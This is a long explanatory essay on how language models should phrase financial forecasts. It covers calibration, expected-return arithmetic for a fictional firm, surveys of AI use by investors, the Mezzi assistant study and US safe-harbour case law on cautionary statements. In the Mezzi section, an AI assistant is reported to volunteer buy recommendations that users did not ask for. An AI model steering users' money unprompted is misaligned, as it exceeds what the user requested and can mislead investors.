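# How language models should phrase predictions people may act on financially

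## Predictions that people commit money on

People often ask large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, about money and the future, such as whether a company will meet its sales target, whether a share price will rise, or whether to buy now or wait. Nobody knows the answers yet, but a model can still give a useful reply because published information helps show which outcomes are more probable. The hard part is phrasing the reply so that it conveys how probable an outcome is to a reader who may then invest savings based on it.

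People made predictions that others acted on financially long before language models existed. Company executives publish forecasts and fund managers advertise returns under legal rules about what they may claim and which warnings they must include. Psychologists have spent decades studying what people understand by words such as "probably". More recently, machine-learning researchers have tried to train models to express no more confidence than is justified.

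### Facts, predictions, uncertainty and advice

Larkfield is a fictional company that makes industrial pumps. Early in the year, it published revenue guidance (its own sales forecast) of $500 million for the full year. In October, a user considering buying the shares asks a language model whether Larkfield will meet that guidance. The reply may contain four kinds of statement, and a reader would check each differently.

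| Kind of statement | Example | How to check it |
|---|---|---|
| Fact | "Larkfield reported revenue of $360 million for the first nine months." | Read the company's accounts |
| Prediction | "Larkfield will meet its guidance." | Wait for the full-year results |
| Statement of the model's own uncertainty | "I put the chance at 70%, and I have no information from after August." | Compare many such estimates with what happened |
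| Advice | "Buy the shares before the results come out." | Ask whether the purchase suits this user's savings, debts and plans |

Facts, predictions, statements of uncertainty and advice are easy to confuse. It is a fact that Larkfield's management forecast revenue of $500 million, but the figure itself is a prediction by an interested party. A model that writes "Larkfield's revenue will be $500 million this year" drops the attribution and adopts management's forecast as its own. "Larkfield will probably meet its guidance" combines a prediction with a statement of uncertainty, and one can be wrong when the other is right. Larkfield may miss its target even though 70% was a sound estimate of its chances. Advice also depends on the person's finances. A 70% chance might justify the purchase for someone with money to spare, but not for someone who needs that money for a deposit in March.

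A probability is a number between 0% and 100% that expresses how strongly a forecaster expects something. Giving Larkfield a 70% chance of success means expecting it as strongly as drawing a red ball, blindfolded, from a bag of seven red balls and three blue ones. Larkfield's year happens only once, so its result cannot show whether 70% was the right number, but a long record of forecasts can show whether a forecaster is well calibrated, meaning that the stated probabilities match how often the claims come true. When a well-calibrated forecaster gives claims a 70% chance, about 70% of them come true. If only 60% do, the forecaster is overconfident at that level.

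Most people convey chances in words. A hedge is any word or phrase that lowers the speaker's commitment to a particular claim, such as "may", "I think" or "likely". Hedges that convey a chance, from "possible" to "almost certain", are probability words. A disclaimer, which often appears beside a hedge, is a general notice about the speaker or the service, such as "this is not financial advice". It carries no information about the forecast, because a chatbot can attach the same disclaimer to a prediction it considers 95% likely and to one it considers 55% likely.

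### What ten percentage points are worth

Suppose that the model's probability for Larkfield is 70%. The user expects the share to gain 10% if the company meets its guidance and to lose 20% if it does not. All of these figures are illustrative. The expected return is the average of the two outcomes, each weighted by its chance:

expected return = (chance of success × 10%) − (chance of failure × 20%)

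At a 70% chance of success, the trade's expected return is 7% − 6% = +1%. At 60%, it is 6% − 8% = −2%. The trade breaks even at 66.7%. On a $10,000 stake, the expected result is a gain of $100 at 70% and a loss of $200 at 60%, though the user will actually either gain $1,000 or lose $2,000.

"Likely" is a fair description of both 60% and 70%, and readers attach a wide range of numbers to it. If a failed share purchase loses twice what a successful one gains, buying makes money on average at a 70% chance of success but loses money at 60%, even though success is still more probable than failure. A user told only that success is "likely" may buy or stay out depending on which number they take the word to mean.

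How much precision the user needs depends on the possible gain and loss. The break-even probability is the loss divided by the sum of the loss and the gain, here 20 ÷ (20 + 10), or 66.7%. If the share could instead gain 20% or lose 10%, the threshold would fall to 33.3%, and "likely" would be precise enough. A question about revenue alone doesn't give the model enough information to determine which case applies. The 10% and the 20% are also predictions, made by the user in this example, and a reply about revenue doesn't examine them.

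At 70%, the expected gain is only 1%, before subtracting trading costs and the interest the money could have earned elsewhere. The size of the stake also matters. For someone who bets everything on each trade, even a perfectly calibrated 70% is slightly too low to break even. Winning exactly seven out of ten successive trades would turn $10,000 into about $9,977, because it takes a 25% gain to recover from a 20% loss.

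### How many investors ask

This matters mainly if people move money because of such answers. Surveys give a first indication that they do, though the figures vary widely. At the low end, YouGov found that 14% of American investors without a current financial adviser use AI tools. At the high end, SoFi, an American personal-finance company, reported in its *AI investing survey 2026* (2026) that 75% of investors use AI for decisions.

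Part of the gap comes from what counts as use. The financial website Investing.com surveyed 938 American investors, and 62% said that they had used AI tools to help with investment decisions, according to its press release, *Nearly Two-Thirds Of Retail Investors Now Use AI To Inform Investment Decisions* (2026). The breakdown in Crowdfund Insider's *Survey Indicates Majority of Retail Investors Using AI to Guide Decisions* (2026) is more modest: 24% use the tools regularly, 27% occasionally, and 11% have tried them once or twice. (Crowdfund Insider opens with a figure of 65% for use. In the press release, 65% is the share of AI users who believe that the technology improved their results.)

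British figures show a similar spread. *AI and Investing*, which the polling company Opinium produced with the Investment Association, the fund managers' trade body, found that 32% of all UK adults are likely to turn to AI for guidance. Evidence Investor's *When AI financial advice misleads by design* (2026) reports that 54% of 836 retail investors (private individuals who invest their own money) had used AI to look up investment information. The asset manager Fidelity International found only 23%, but it counted people who use generative AI to support investment decisions, a stricter test than looking up information. Its British sample was 1,000 people out of 13,000 in Europe and Asia Pacific, according to IFA Magazine's *One in four UK retail investors now use AI*. International Adviser's *One in four UK retail investors uses AI to inform financial decisions* reports AI use of 36% among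 investors aged 18 to 34 and 5% among those over 55.

Several of these companies serve people who manage their money online, and a sample that leans towards such people will overstate AI use in the wider population. The same caution applies to the survey by Finimize (2026), an investment-news service, which reported that 40.9% of retail investors used AI for research at least weekly in the third quarter of 2026. A safe reading is that a substantial minority of investors consult AI fairly regularly and many more have tried it.

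PBS News' *When managing your money* (2026) cites a 2025 survey of 2,000 American adults by Pearl.com, a professional services platform, in which 19% said they had lost more than $100 by following a chatbot's financial advice. Respondents judged for themselves what caused their losses, so the figure is weak evidence about the quality of the advice, but better evidence that people follow it.

Records of behaviour, unlike surveys, don't depend on anyone's memory. A team that includes a researcher at HEC Paris examined more than 1.7 million stock-related queries on one of China's largest generative-AI platforms and found retail investors using it to research listed firms and interpret what those firms publish. The Larkfield question is a request of this kind. *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025) reports that stock trading volume fell significantly during ChatGPT outages. It fell further for companies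 that had released news just before or during the outage, when investors would most want help interpreting it. The effect was also stronger where short-term institutional investors held more of the shares, so part of it reflects trading by professionals.

### From prompt to trade

Outages show that trading depends on the tool, but they don't show what it told investors. For *Generative AI and Retail Investment* (2026), Valerie Baldinger, a doctoral researcher at New York University, obtained de-identified data from Mezzi, a wealth-management platform for American retail investors. Mezzi introduced an assistant that runs on ChatGPT and Gemini in November 2024. The data link each investor's prompts and the assistant's answers to the investor's later transactions and holdings. *Your Portfolio on AI* (Gupta, 2026) puts the number of prompt-and-answer pairs at 70,000. Arpit Gupta chairs Baldinger's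 doctoral committee, so his account is not an independent check on the study.

Investors began to use the assistant at different times, so a staggered difference-in-differences analysis can compare the change in each investor's behaviour after adoption with the change over the same period among investors who had not yet adopted it. A general swing in the market affects both groups and cancels out. Baldinger found that adoption raised investment in index funds, relative to individual stocks, by 7.6 percentage points. An index fund holds all or most of the shares in a market, so a fall in any one company's shares usually has little effect on it. According to Gupta, index funds had made up about a third of new purchases before adoption, and the shift was still present nine months later.

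Baldinger also estimated the effect on what she calls return loss, the expected return that investors forgo because they hold too few different assets for the risk they bear. It fell by an average of 0.43 percentage points, worth about $430 a year on a portfolio of $100,000. For less diversified portfolios, it fell by 1.01 percentage points. These are estimates of expected return, so they don't mean that adopters earned that much more over the period.

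The assistant often gave advice to people who had not asked for any. Gupta reports that investors asked about buying a fund in 3.5% of prompts, while 18% of answers recommended buying one. Investors acted within ten trading days on 36% of the answers that recommended buying. Some of them would presumably have bought anyway, and the percentage alone doesn't show how many.

In December 2025 Mezzi rewrote its system prompt, the standing instruction that the model receives before every query, to encourage recommendations of specific securities. It reversed the change in January. The share of answers that explicitly recommended buying rose from 18% to 33%, then fell to 6%. The fund share of purchases rose by 8 points while the new instruction was in force and fell by 8 points afterwards. Investors did not choose the timing, so a growing taste for index funds is a poor explanation for a rise followed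 by a fall. However, this was a single episode at the turn of the year, when many people rearrange their investments for tax reasons. For anyone who decides how a model should phrase its answers, this is still the most telling result in the study, because customers' purchases changed when the company changed the instruction.

The study has considerable limits. All the data come from one platform, whose customers had linked their accounts to it, and the main estimate applies to those who chose to adopt the assistant. Gupta reports that adopters showed no separate trend beforehand and that the effect appeared in the month of adoption. That fits a causal effect, but it would also fit investors who decided to sort out their finances and, as a result, both opened the assistant and bought an index fund. The assistant could also see each user's holdings, and users were more likely to follow answers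 that drew on them. A general chatbot doesn't have this information unless the user supplies it. Finally, the study measures the effect of recommendations, not of how they are phrased. Finding out whether investors would have traded differently had the assistant written "70%" instead of "likely" would require experiments that vary confidence and wording directly.

The benefit may also depend on the question. *AI Financial Advice*, a working paper from the National Bureau of Economic Research, is consistent with Baldinger's results. In that study, a representative sample of people wrote their own prompts about spending and investing, and the researchers gave these to GPT-5.2 and simulated a lifetime of following the replies. The advice moved people towards diversified funds and larger savings. But when Carlin, Israelsen and Wazzan collected daily stock recommendations from several models for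 *AI Managed Household Portfolios* (2026), the portfolios were undiversified. The models mainly picked companies that were getting media attention, and the picks did not earn statistically significant abnormal returns. A user who asks about Larkfield has already settled on a single company, which is closer to the second case.

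## The American safe harbour for company forecasts

The question about Larkfield starts from a forecast that Larkfield's own managers published, and American law has special rules for such forecasts. The best-known is the safe harbour in the Private Securities Litigation Reform Act of 1995. A safe harbour protects a speaker from liability if the speaker meets stated conditions, and this one is the reason so many company announcements end with a paragraph about "forward-looking statements". One of its conditions concerns the warnings that accompany a forecast, so it is a natural place to look for guidance on how a language model should phrase its own forecasts.

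### Why Congress protected forecasts

For decades the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), the federal agency that regulates American securities markets, kept forecasts out of company filings. According to Brinker's *Adding Meaning to "Meaningful Cautionary Statements"* (2012), officials thought forecasts unreliable and feared that unsophisticated investors would put too much weight on them. But in an inquiry that reported in 1969, the SEC found that most investment decisions rested on estimates of future earnings. Ten years later it adopted Rules 175 and 3b-6, which protected forecasts in company filings if the company had a reasonable basis for them and made them in good faith.

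These rules gave companies little practical help. Horwich (2010) explains in *Cleaning the Murky Safe Harbor for Forward-Looking Statements* that a court could not decide whether a manager had acted in good faith without examining the facts. That required discovery, the stage of a lawsuit in which the parties hand over documents and answer questions under oath. Discovery is so expensive that companies often settle to avoid it.

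By 1995 supporters of reform argued that lawsuits had silenced managers. One told the Senate that executives were afraid to talk about their companies' future, according to the Congressional Record (1995). The committee that reconciled the House and Senate bills wrote that this fear had "muzzled corporate management". Its evidence was fairly thin. It cited a study in which more than two-thirds of venture capital firms were reluctant to discuss their performance, and anecdotes about lawyers who told clients to say as little as possible. President Clinton vetoed the final bill, and Congress overrode the veto.

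It is unclear how far the Act achieved its aim. Early research that Horwich cites found at most a modest rise in forecasts. FindLaw's *Securities Litigation* reports that the SEC also observed that companies had not used the safe harbour to publish more or better forecasts, and gives the shortage of court rulings on the new law as one explanation. The effect on lawsuits was clearer. A 2007 study found that companies had become significantly less likely to be sued after warning of disappointing earnings.

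### Which statements and which speakers

The operative text is *§ 78u–5* of the U.S. Code, and a parallel section covers claims under the Securities Act of 1933. In ordinary use, a forward-looking statement is a statement about the future, as opposed to one about present or past facts. The statute defines the term with a list:

- projections of revenue, income, earnings per share, capital spending, dividends or other financial items;
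- management's plans and objectives for future operations, including those for products and services;
- statements of future economic performance;
- the assumptions behind any of these;
- reports by an outside reviewer whom the company has retained, so far as they assess the company's forecast;
- any other projections that the SEC adds by rule.

Larkfield's $500 million guidance is a projection of revenue, so the definition covers it. The definition also covers the assumption of steady steel prices, if the company states it. It doesn't cover the $360 million that Larkfield has already earned, and putting that figure in the same sentence as the forecast doesn't protect it. The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, holds that the factual part of a mixed statement stays unprotected, according to the commentary to its model jury instruction *Securities—Forward-Looking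 Statements*.

The safe harbour protects only certain speakers. It covers the issuer, the company whose securities investors buy, if the company must file regular reports with the SEC when it makes the statement. It also covers the issuer's officers, directors and employees when they speak for it, and an outside reviewer whom the issuer has retained and who speaks on its behalf. It covers an underwriter, a bank that helps a company sell its securities, only for information that the issuer provided or that derives from such information. It does not cover a newspaper columnist or an independent analyst who predicts Larkfield's revenue.

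### Three routes to protection

A protected speaker can escape liability through cautionary statements, immateriality or the plaintiff's failure to prove actual knowledge.

**Cautionary statements.** The speaker identifies the forecast as forward-looking and adds "meaningful cautionary statements" naming important factors that could make the result differ materially. Larkfield might write: "We expect revenue of $500 million this year. This is a forward-looking statement. Two customers place a third of our orders, and a delay by either would reduce our revenue." Many cases have addressed how specific the warning must be, but boilerplate that would fit any company is unlikely to be enough. The rule is looser for speech. An executive on a conference call can say that the statement is a forecast, that results might differ materially, and that a named, readily available document sets out the factors.

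**Immateriality.** A statement is material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. Vague optimism usually fails that test. *Forward-Looking Statements*, a guide by the law firm Venable, describes a case in which a court treated a company's talk of a "fantastic year" as ordinary corporate cheerfulness. But Larkfield could hardly argue that investors ignore a revenue figure from management.

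**No proof of actual knowledge.** Even if the forecast carried no warning, the speaker escapes liability if the plaintiff fails to prove that the speaker actually knew it was false or misleading. If the speaker is a company, the plaintiff must prove that an executive officer made or approved the forecast with that knowledge. This is harder to prove than deliberate or conscious recklessness, which the Ninth Circuit accepts for forecasts outside the safe harbour. A finance director who repeated the $500 million figure while consciously ignoring signs of trouble in the order book might be reckless without actually knowing that the figure was false.

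The statute also has procedural rules that address the cost of lawsuits. A court deciding whether to dismiss a case must consider the cautionary statements that the company cites, even if the investor's complaint leaves them out. If the company asks for summary judgment (a ruling without a trial) under the safe harbour, the court must halt most discovery until it decides. The section does not require a company to update an old forecast.

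### When the speaker knows that the forecast is false

Suppose Larkfield's finance director publishes the $500 million forecast with specific warnings that look adequate, but believes from internal projections that revenue will be about $450 million. The director has actual knowledge that the forecast is false, and whether the safe harbour still applies depends on how a court reads the word "or" between the routes.

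On a plain reading, "or" means that any one route is enough, so the warnings protect the forecast whatever the director believed. The federal appeals court in New York took this view in a 2010 case against American Express, holding that Congress had written the provision "in the disjunctive", according to Kramer Levin's *Second Circuit Holds That PSLRA's Safe Harbor Provisions Shield American Express*. Cooley's *Important 9th Circuit Private Securities Litigation Reform Act Case Decided Today* reports that the Ninth Circuit agreed the same year in a case about the company Cutera. The Ninth Circuit's jury instruction, last updated in August 2026, still describes meaningful cautions and lack of actual knowledge as alternatives.

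Horwich defends this reading using the Act's wording and history. If actual knowledge always defeated the warnings, the cautionary route would protect almost nobody, because speakers without such knowledge are already protected. Courts would also have to investigate what managers believed before dismissing a case, a requirement that had made the 1979 rules so ineffective.

Brinker accepts that the routes are alternatives but argues that a warning is not "meaningful" if it conceals what the speaker knows, however many risks it lists. Brinker would require cautionary statements to be substantive, specific to the company, tailored to the forecast and reasonably open about any knowledge that the forecast is or will be false. The finance director would have to disclose the internal projections to gain protection. Other critics go further and would require the conditions to be met together, so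 that knowing that a forecast was false always removed the protection.

The plain reading fits the grammar better, and Brinker acknowledges that most courts follow it. Critics object mainly to its consequences, and Horwich concedes that there may be policy reasons for a different rule. Still, the plain reading doesn't protect every knowingly false forecast. Executives usually know that a forecast is false because they know some present fact, such as a cancelled order, and a warning that customers "may" cancel orders can mislead if one already has. *Growing Exceptions, Shrinking PSLRA Safe Harbor* (Roberts, 2026) discusses whether such an omission takes a risk warning out of the safe harbour.

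### Private lawsuits and excluded forecasts

The safe harbour applies only to private lawsuits under the federal securities statutes, so it is no defence against an SEC enforcement action or a criminal prosecution. Even on the plain reading, the finance director could defeat the shareholders' claim and then face the SEC over the same forecast.

The statute also excludes certain companies, transactions and documents, however good the warnings are:

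| Exclusion | Meaning |
|---|---|
| Companies with a recent record | In the previous three years, a conviction for specified offences or a government-obtained order under the antifraud rules |
| Blank-check offerings | Sales of securities by a company with no specific business plan beyond merging with or buying another |
| Penny-stock issuers | Companies with very low-priced shares, usually traded off the main exchanges |
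| Rollups | Transactions that combine partnerships into a new entity |
| Going-private transactions | Deals that take a company's shares off the public market |
| Tender offers | Public offers to buy shares directly from shareholders |
| Initial public offerings (IPOs) | A company's first sale of shares to the public |
| Formal financial statements | Accounts that follow generally accepted accounting principles |
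| Investment companies | Registration statements and other documents that funds issue |
| Partnerships, limited liability companies and direct participation programmes | Forecasts about their offerings or operations |
| Beneficial-ownership reports | Filings in which large shareholders disclose their stakes |

*Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which Claude's developer Anthropic filed with the SEC on October 26, describes the planned share sale as an initial public offering and notes that no public market for the shares had existed before. The filing has 90 pages on risk, according to ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026). Because the statutory safe harbour excludes IPOs, it does not cover forecasts Anthropic makes in connection with the offering, however much the company discloses about risk. Once a newly listed company is filing regular reports, its later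 guidance can qualify.

The safe harbour excludes forecasts made in an initial public offering, where liability can be especially strict. If a registration statement contains a materially incorrect projection, investors may be able to recover from the company under section 11 of the Securities Act without showing that anyone meant to deceive them.

The SEC can narrow the exclusions by rule, without Congress, but neither appears to have changed them in 2025 or 2026. The official text lists no amendment since 1995, and the Ninth Circuit's commentary of August 2026 still lists IPOs as excluded. The SEC proposed several other reforms to encourage companies to go public, including easier registration and optional half-yearly reporting. Dunshee (2026) reviews these proposals and describes no change to the exclusions. By June 2026, the only final rule in the group concerned enforcement settlements.

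In February 2026 the SEC's chair, Paul Atkins, suggested a "safe harbor" for companies that fail to disclose the effects of widely publicised events, according to The D&O Diary's *SEC Chair Atkins Proposed Further Securities Litigation and Disclosure Reform* (2026). This would protect certain omissions, not forecasts in an IPO. Foley & Lardner's *SEC Chair Paul Atkins Pushes Risk Factor Reform* (2026) describes the suggestion as only a concept at that stage, with no formal rulemaking under way.

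### The older "bespeaks caution" doctrine

A company outside the statute may still be able to rely on the "bespeaks caution" doctrine, a defence that judges developed before 1995. A court reads the forecast with the warnings around it and asks whether together they could have misled a reasonable investor. If the warnings are strong enough, the forecast is immaterial and the claim fails.

In a well-known 1993 case about a casino owned by Donald Trump, investors sued over projections in an offering prospectus. The appeals court upheld the dismissal of their claim because the warnings "served to negate any potentially misleading effect" of the projections. Congress later drew on this doctrine when it wrote the cautionary route.

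According to Venable, every federal circuit recognises some form of the bespeaks caution doctrine, and private companies can use it as well as public ones. It matters most where the statute doesn't apply, as with IPOs, tender offers and limited liability companies. In a case about Infonet, a court judged the forecasts in the IPO prospectus under the doctrine and later forecasts under the statute. Anthropic's 90 pages could matter under the doctrine too if an investor sued over a forecast in its prospectus. Rule 175 also protects forecasts in documents filed with the SEC, including an IPO prospectus, if the company made them in good faith and with a reasonable basis.

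Forecasts outside the statutory safe harbour have less certain protection than those inside it, and the details vary between circuits. Venable advises that the speaker must generally have had no intent to deceive. In the Ninth Circuit, an investor suing over such a forecast must prove that the speaker did not believe it, had no reasonable basis for believing it, or knew undisclosed facts that seriously undermined it.

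### Larkfield's forecast and a chatbot's

Suppose Larkfield is an established listed company and published its guidance in a press release. It ends the year with revenue of $470 million, the shares fall, and an investor sues. Larkfield files regular reports with the SEC, its guidance is a projection of revenue, and no exclusion applies. If the release identified the forecast as a forecast and warned specifically about the two large customers, the company has a strong argument for early dismissal. If the warnings were poor, the investor would still have to prove that an executive knew the forecast was false. The statute did not require Larkfield to revise the figure in October, even if the outlook had changed since the start of the year.

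Suppose the user bought the shares after a general-purpose chatbot wrote: "Larkfield will probably meet its guidance. I put the chance at 70%." This is also a prediction about revenue, but the safe harbour does not cover the chatbot's developer. The developer is not Larkfield or one of its officers, directors or employees. Larkfield did not retain it to review the forecast, and it is not underwriting Larkfield's securities. Adding Larkfield's cautionary paragraph to the reply, word for word, would not change this.

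Some cases are less clear. If Larkfield ran a chatbot on its own investor-relations page, a court might treat the replies as Larkfield's statements. A developer may also be a listed company itself, as Google's parent Alphabet is. Because the statute doesn't expressly limit protection to an issuer's forecasts about its own business, a lawyer could argue that it protects Alphabet when Gemini discusses Larkfield. That would stretch a law that Congress wrote to encourage managers to talk about their own companies. It would also give listed AI developers a near-immunity that their unlisted competitors lacked, because executives don't approve individual chatbot replies and investors could almost never prove that an executive knew a reply was false or misleading.

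The statute doesn't determine what the chatbot should have written, and falling outside its safe harbour doesn't make the chatbot's developer liable. An investor who sued for securities fraud would still have to prove, among other things, a material misrepresentation, an intent to deceive (which lower courts generally take to include recklessness) and a loss that the misrepresentation caused.

The most useful part of the analogy is that the safe harbour pairs a forecast with the particular facts that could defeat it. "Two customers place a third of Larkfield's orders, and a delay by either could cause a miss" gives the user something to check, unlike "This is not financial advice". But the statute doesn't require a probability. Larkfield could publish the same forecast and warnings whether its managers thought success 55% or 95% likely, and the user in the earlier example needs to know whether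 the chance is above 66.7%. Under most courts' reading, good warnings can protect even a forecast that the speaker disbelieves. The Ninth Circuit's test for unprotected forecasts is a better starting point for a chatbot, because it depends on whether the speaker believed the forecast, had reasonable grounds for it and withheld facts that seriously undermined it.

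## What makes a caution meaningful in court

A company can protect a forecast under the safe harbour by adding "meaningful cautionary statements", but Congress did not define the phrase. Judge Easterbrook (2004), in *Asher v. Baxter International Incorporated*, complained that the requirement "is not itself meaningful". Federal appeals courts have worked out its meaning case by case, comparing forecasts with their warnings and with what the company knew at the time.

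Most of these rulings came early in a lawsuit, when the company asks for dismissal and the judge must assume the investors' allegations are true. They show which warnings are good enough, but not whether the companies did what the investors alleged.

### Specific warnings that bear on the forecast

In August 1996 Ivax, a maker of generic drugs, reported a quarterly loss but told investors it expected reorders to improve as customers used up their stock. At the end of September it forecast a loss of $43 million for the third quarter. In November it announced the loss was $179 million. This included a $104 million write-down of goodwill, the amount a company has paid for other businesses beyond the value of their separate assets. Ivax had not mentioned a write-down in either earlier announcement.

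Ivax had attached a paragraph of warnings to each announcement. In August it warned that competitors would affect reorders, that its banks might not waive a default on its loan, and that nobody could predict the timing of price competition in generic drugs. Judge Cox (1999), in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation*, held that the warnings were detailed enough to protect Ivax's forecasts because they described what could go wrong at this company and with what effect. Ivax needed only to warn of risks "of a significance similar to that actually realized", not to name the exact problem that occurred.

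The ruling was generous to Ivax, since a warning about reorders hardly prepares anyone for a $104 million accounting charge. The SEC objected that it seemed to protect a company that knowingly left out a fact far more important than all the risks it listed. The Eleventh Circuit refused to rehear the case in *Harris v. Ivax Corporation* (2000), and the judges replied only that nobody had made this argument to them and that they had not considered it.

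American Express had less success with its warning. It lost $182 million on high-yield bonds, the debt of riskier borrowers, in the first quarter of 2001. In May it told investors that it expected losses for the rest of the year to be "substantially lower", but warned that "potential deterioration in the high-yield sector" could cause further losses. In July it announced another loss of $826 million.

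In *Slayton v. American Express*, the federal appeals court in New York found this warning too vague, according to the National Law Review's *Second Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of Securities Fraud Complaint* (2010). Executives had heard that defaults were also threatening the company's supposedly safer securities, which were built from such bonds. The warning didn't mention this danger and didn't change as the company learned more. American Express still won because the investors could not raise a strong enough inference that its executives disbelieved the forecast.

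Both companies wrote about their own business, but Ivax explained several ways its forecast could fail. A warning that bonds may deteriorate and cause losses adds little to the obvious point that a forecast of lower losses may be wrong.

### The main risks, kept up to date

Baxter forecast that in 2002 its revenue would grow by a percentage in the "low teens", its earnings per share would grow in the "mid teens", and its operations would generate at least $500 million in cash. The forecast came with a long warning that covered interest rates, competition, manufacturing capacity, regulation, currency movements and legal developments involving particular models of its dialysis filters, among other things. When Baxter published disappointing second-quarter results that July, its shares fell from $43 to $32.

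The investors said that Baxter had not disclosed more pressing problems. It had closed two plants that were its main source of low-cost dialysis products, and a sterility failure had forced it to destroy several batches of another product at a cost of more than $10 million. Easterbrook agreed with Baxter that the warning was more than boilerplate and that a company need not foresee what will go wrong. But he refused to dismiss the case, because nothing yet showed that the listed items were the principal risks when Baxter made its forecasts, and the list had stayed the same while plants closed and batches failed. If such a list were enough, any company could name its lines of business, add that each might have problems, and imply that it foresaw none.

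The ruling is hard on companies, because a court often can't tell which risks were the principal ones until the parties have exchanged documents, and Congress wanted to spare companies that expense. But its test is probably the most useful one for readers, because a list of twenty possible problems is little help to someone who can't tell which two matter.

### Warnings about things that have already happened

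Harman, a maker of audio and car electronics, forecast in April 2007 that it would sell 618,000 satellite-navigation devices in the financial year ending that June. It had sold only 300,000 in the first nine months. An analyst asked whether the company still expected to pass 600,000, and the chief executive answered, "We do, and we said so." He also said the European market had become extremely competitive. In its annual report, the company warned that sales could suffer if it failed to bring out new and better products.

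The investors alleged that the devices in Harman's warehouses were already obsolete because the company had changed the design earlier that year. Harman missed its forecast by more than 200,000 units. Judge Rogers (2015), in *In re Harman International Industries*, held that on these allegations the warnings could not protect the forecast, because parts of them were boilerplate and the rest misled investors by presenting an existing problem as a possible one. Rogers borrowed an earlier case's analogy of a hiker who warns a companion that there might be a ditch ahead while knowing that the Grand Canyon is a foot away.

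The appeals court could decide this without settling what Harman's executives knew, because a warning can misdescribe the facts regardless of what its writer believes. Orrick's *Storm Warning for Safe Harbor* reports that the Supreme Court declined to hear Harman's appeal, which left lower courts divided over whether a speaker's state of mind affects whether a warning is meaningful. Harman settled the case for $28.25 million in 2017, according to Cohen Milstein, the investors' law firm.

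A warning can also mislead when no forecast accompanies it. In the spring of 2018, Google's investigators found a bug in its social network, Google+, that had let outside developers collect private profile data for three years. Google's parent company, Alphabet, had warned in its last annual report that customers might leave "if our security measures are breached". In its next two quarterly reports, Alphabet referred investors to that warning and said its risks had not materially changed. Judge Ikuta (2021), in *In re Alphabet, Inc. Securities Litigation*, allowed the claim over those two reports to proceed.

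The law firm Davis Polk explains that the judges faulted Alphabet for not telling readers that some of the risks "may already have come to fruition". The Ninth Circuit followed the same reasoning in *Amalgamated Bank v. Facebook, Inc.* (2023), where Facebook had warned that misuse of its users' data could harm its business. The Supreme Court agreed to review the Facebook decision but dismissed the case in 2024 without ruling on the question.

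### Forecasts mixed with present facts

In 2017 Tesla announced a goal of producing 5,000 Model 3 cars a week by the end of the year. Shearman & Sterling's *Ninth Circuit Affirms Dismissal Of A Putative Securities Class Action* reports that the company later said it was "on track" and that "no issues" would prevent it from meeting the target. Investors alleged that employees had warned the target was out of reach and that Tesla was struggling to automate its production lines. In November Tesla admitted it would miss the target. It had warned of possible delays in its filings and noted that it had never built cars in such numbers.

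The investors in *Wochos v. Tesla* argued that "on track" was a false statement about the present, which the safe harbour doesn't protect. Severson & Werson report that the Ninth Circuit disagreed. The court reasoned that anyone who announces a goal implies that it is achievable in present circumstances, so a company that adds "we are on track" merely repeats the goal. If such implied claims counted as separate facts, the safe harbour would protect no goals. Davis Polk's *Ninth Circuit affirms dismissal of securities class action against Tesla* (2021) adds that disagreement inside the company was not enough on its own to sustain the claim.

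Cox had used a similar test for Ivax's statement that its unusual challenges "are now behind us". The sentence is in the present tense, but only later events could show whether it was true, so he treated it as a forecast. If Larkfield announces in October that it is "on track for $500 million", that is also a forecast. But if it announces that customers have already signed for $140 million of deliveries before the end of the year, anyone with access to the contracts can check the claim that day, and a warning would not excuse the claim if it were false.

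When management says Larkfield is "on track" to meet its guidance, it is repeating its own forecast, so citing the statement as support for that forecast is circular. A chatbot could easily do this by writing "Larkfield will probably meet its guidance, because management says it is on track."

### Opinions and what they rest on

Speakers often soften a claim with "we believe" or "I think". In *Omnicare* (2015), the Supreme Court considered what speakers commit themselves to by using those words. Omnicare supplied medicines to nursing-home residents. When it sold shares, it told investors that it believed its contracts with drug makers and customers were lawful. The federal government later sued the company, alleging that it had taken illegal payments from drug makers.

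The Court held that a sincere opinion is not a false statement of fact merely because it turns out to be wrong. But it can still mislead if the speaker leaves out facts about its basis that conflict with what a reasonable reader would assume. The Court's examples include a company that says it believes its conduct is lawful without having consulted a lawyer, or while knowing that the government takes the opposite view.

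Under *Omnicare*, speakers need not disclose every fact against their opinion, because readers understand that people form opinions by weighing conflicting evidence. The surrounding hedges and disclaimers also affect what a reader would assume. The case concerned documents for a share sale, but appeals courts have since applied its reasoning to ordinary securities fraud claims.

The principle is quite demanding for a chatbot. A user who reads "I think Larkfield will meet its guidance" in October will probably assume that the model has taken the latest results into account. If the model is relying on last year's accounts, "I think" does not correct that assumption, so the reply should give the date of the information.

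### Puffery

Lawyers call vague optimism that courts treat as immaterial "puffery." Unlike a forecast, puffery can't be confirmed or refuted by any later result. For example, "Larkfield has a bright future" is puffery, while "Larkfield's revenue will reach $500 million this year" is a forecast.

The same adjective can be puffery in one sentence and a factual claim in another. Harman wrote in its annual report that sales of its navigation devices "were very strong during fiscal 2007". A lower court dismissed this as puffery because "strong" is subjective. Rogers disagreed because the sentence named a product and a completed year, so investors could plausibly read it as a description of what had happened. She contrasted it with "business remained strong", a statement from an earlier case that she cited as too vague to be material.

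On August 14, 2025, a California district court dismissed investors' claim that the software company GitLab had exaggerated what its AI products could do. *2025's Defining AI Securities Litigation* (Pao, Waxman and Piroli, 2026) attributes the dismissal partly to phrases such as "we believe" and "we feel", which the judge read as signs of optimism, and so as puffery. The National Law Review's *Not Just Copyright Litigation* (2025) describes what appears to be the same case, without naming the company, and reports that the judge treated projections about the financial effects of AI features as protected forecasts.

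The court accepted a fairly generic warning. The company had told investors that its forecasts involved risks and that "any of the assumptions could prove inaccurate or incorrect". Any company could publish that sentence about any forecast, so the ruling is hard to reconcile with *Harman* if the warning contained nothing more. But the complaint had other weaknesses, as the investors failed to identify any AI feature that did not work as advertised. The ruling is therefore weak support for generic warnings, though it shows that a company can sometimes succeed with one.

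### The argument for carrying the norms over

These norms don't bind a chatbot's developer, but they might still be a good model for its answers. The argument runs as follows:

1. The user relies on the model's forecast when deciding what to do with money.
2. Specific risks help the user judge how far to trust the forecast, and boilerplate does not.
3. A speaker who expects someone to rely on a forecast should include information that helps that person judge it, if this costs little.
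4. Therefore, the model should name specific risks.

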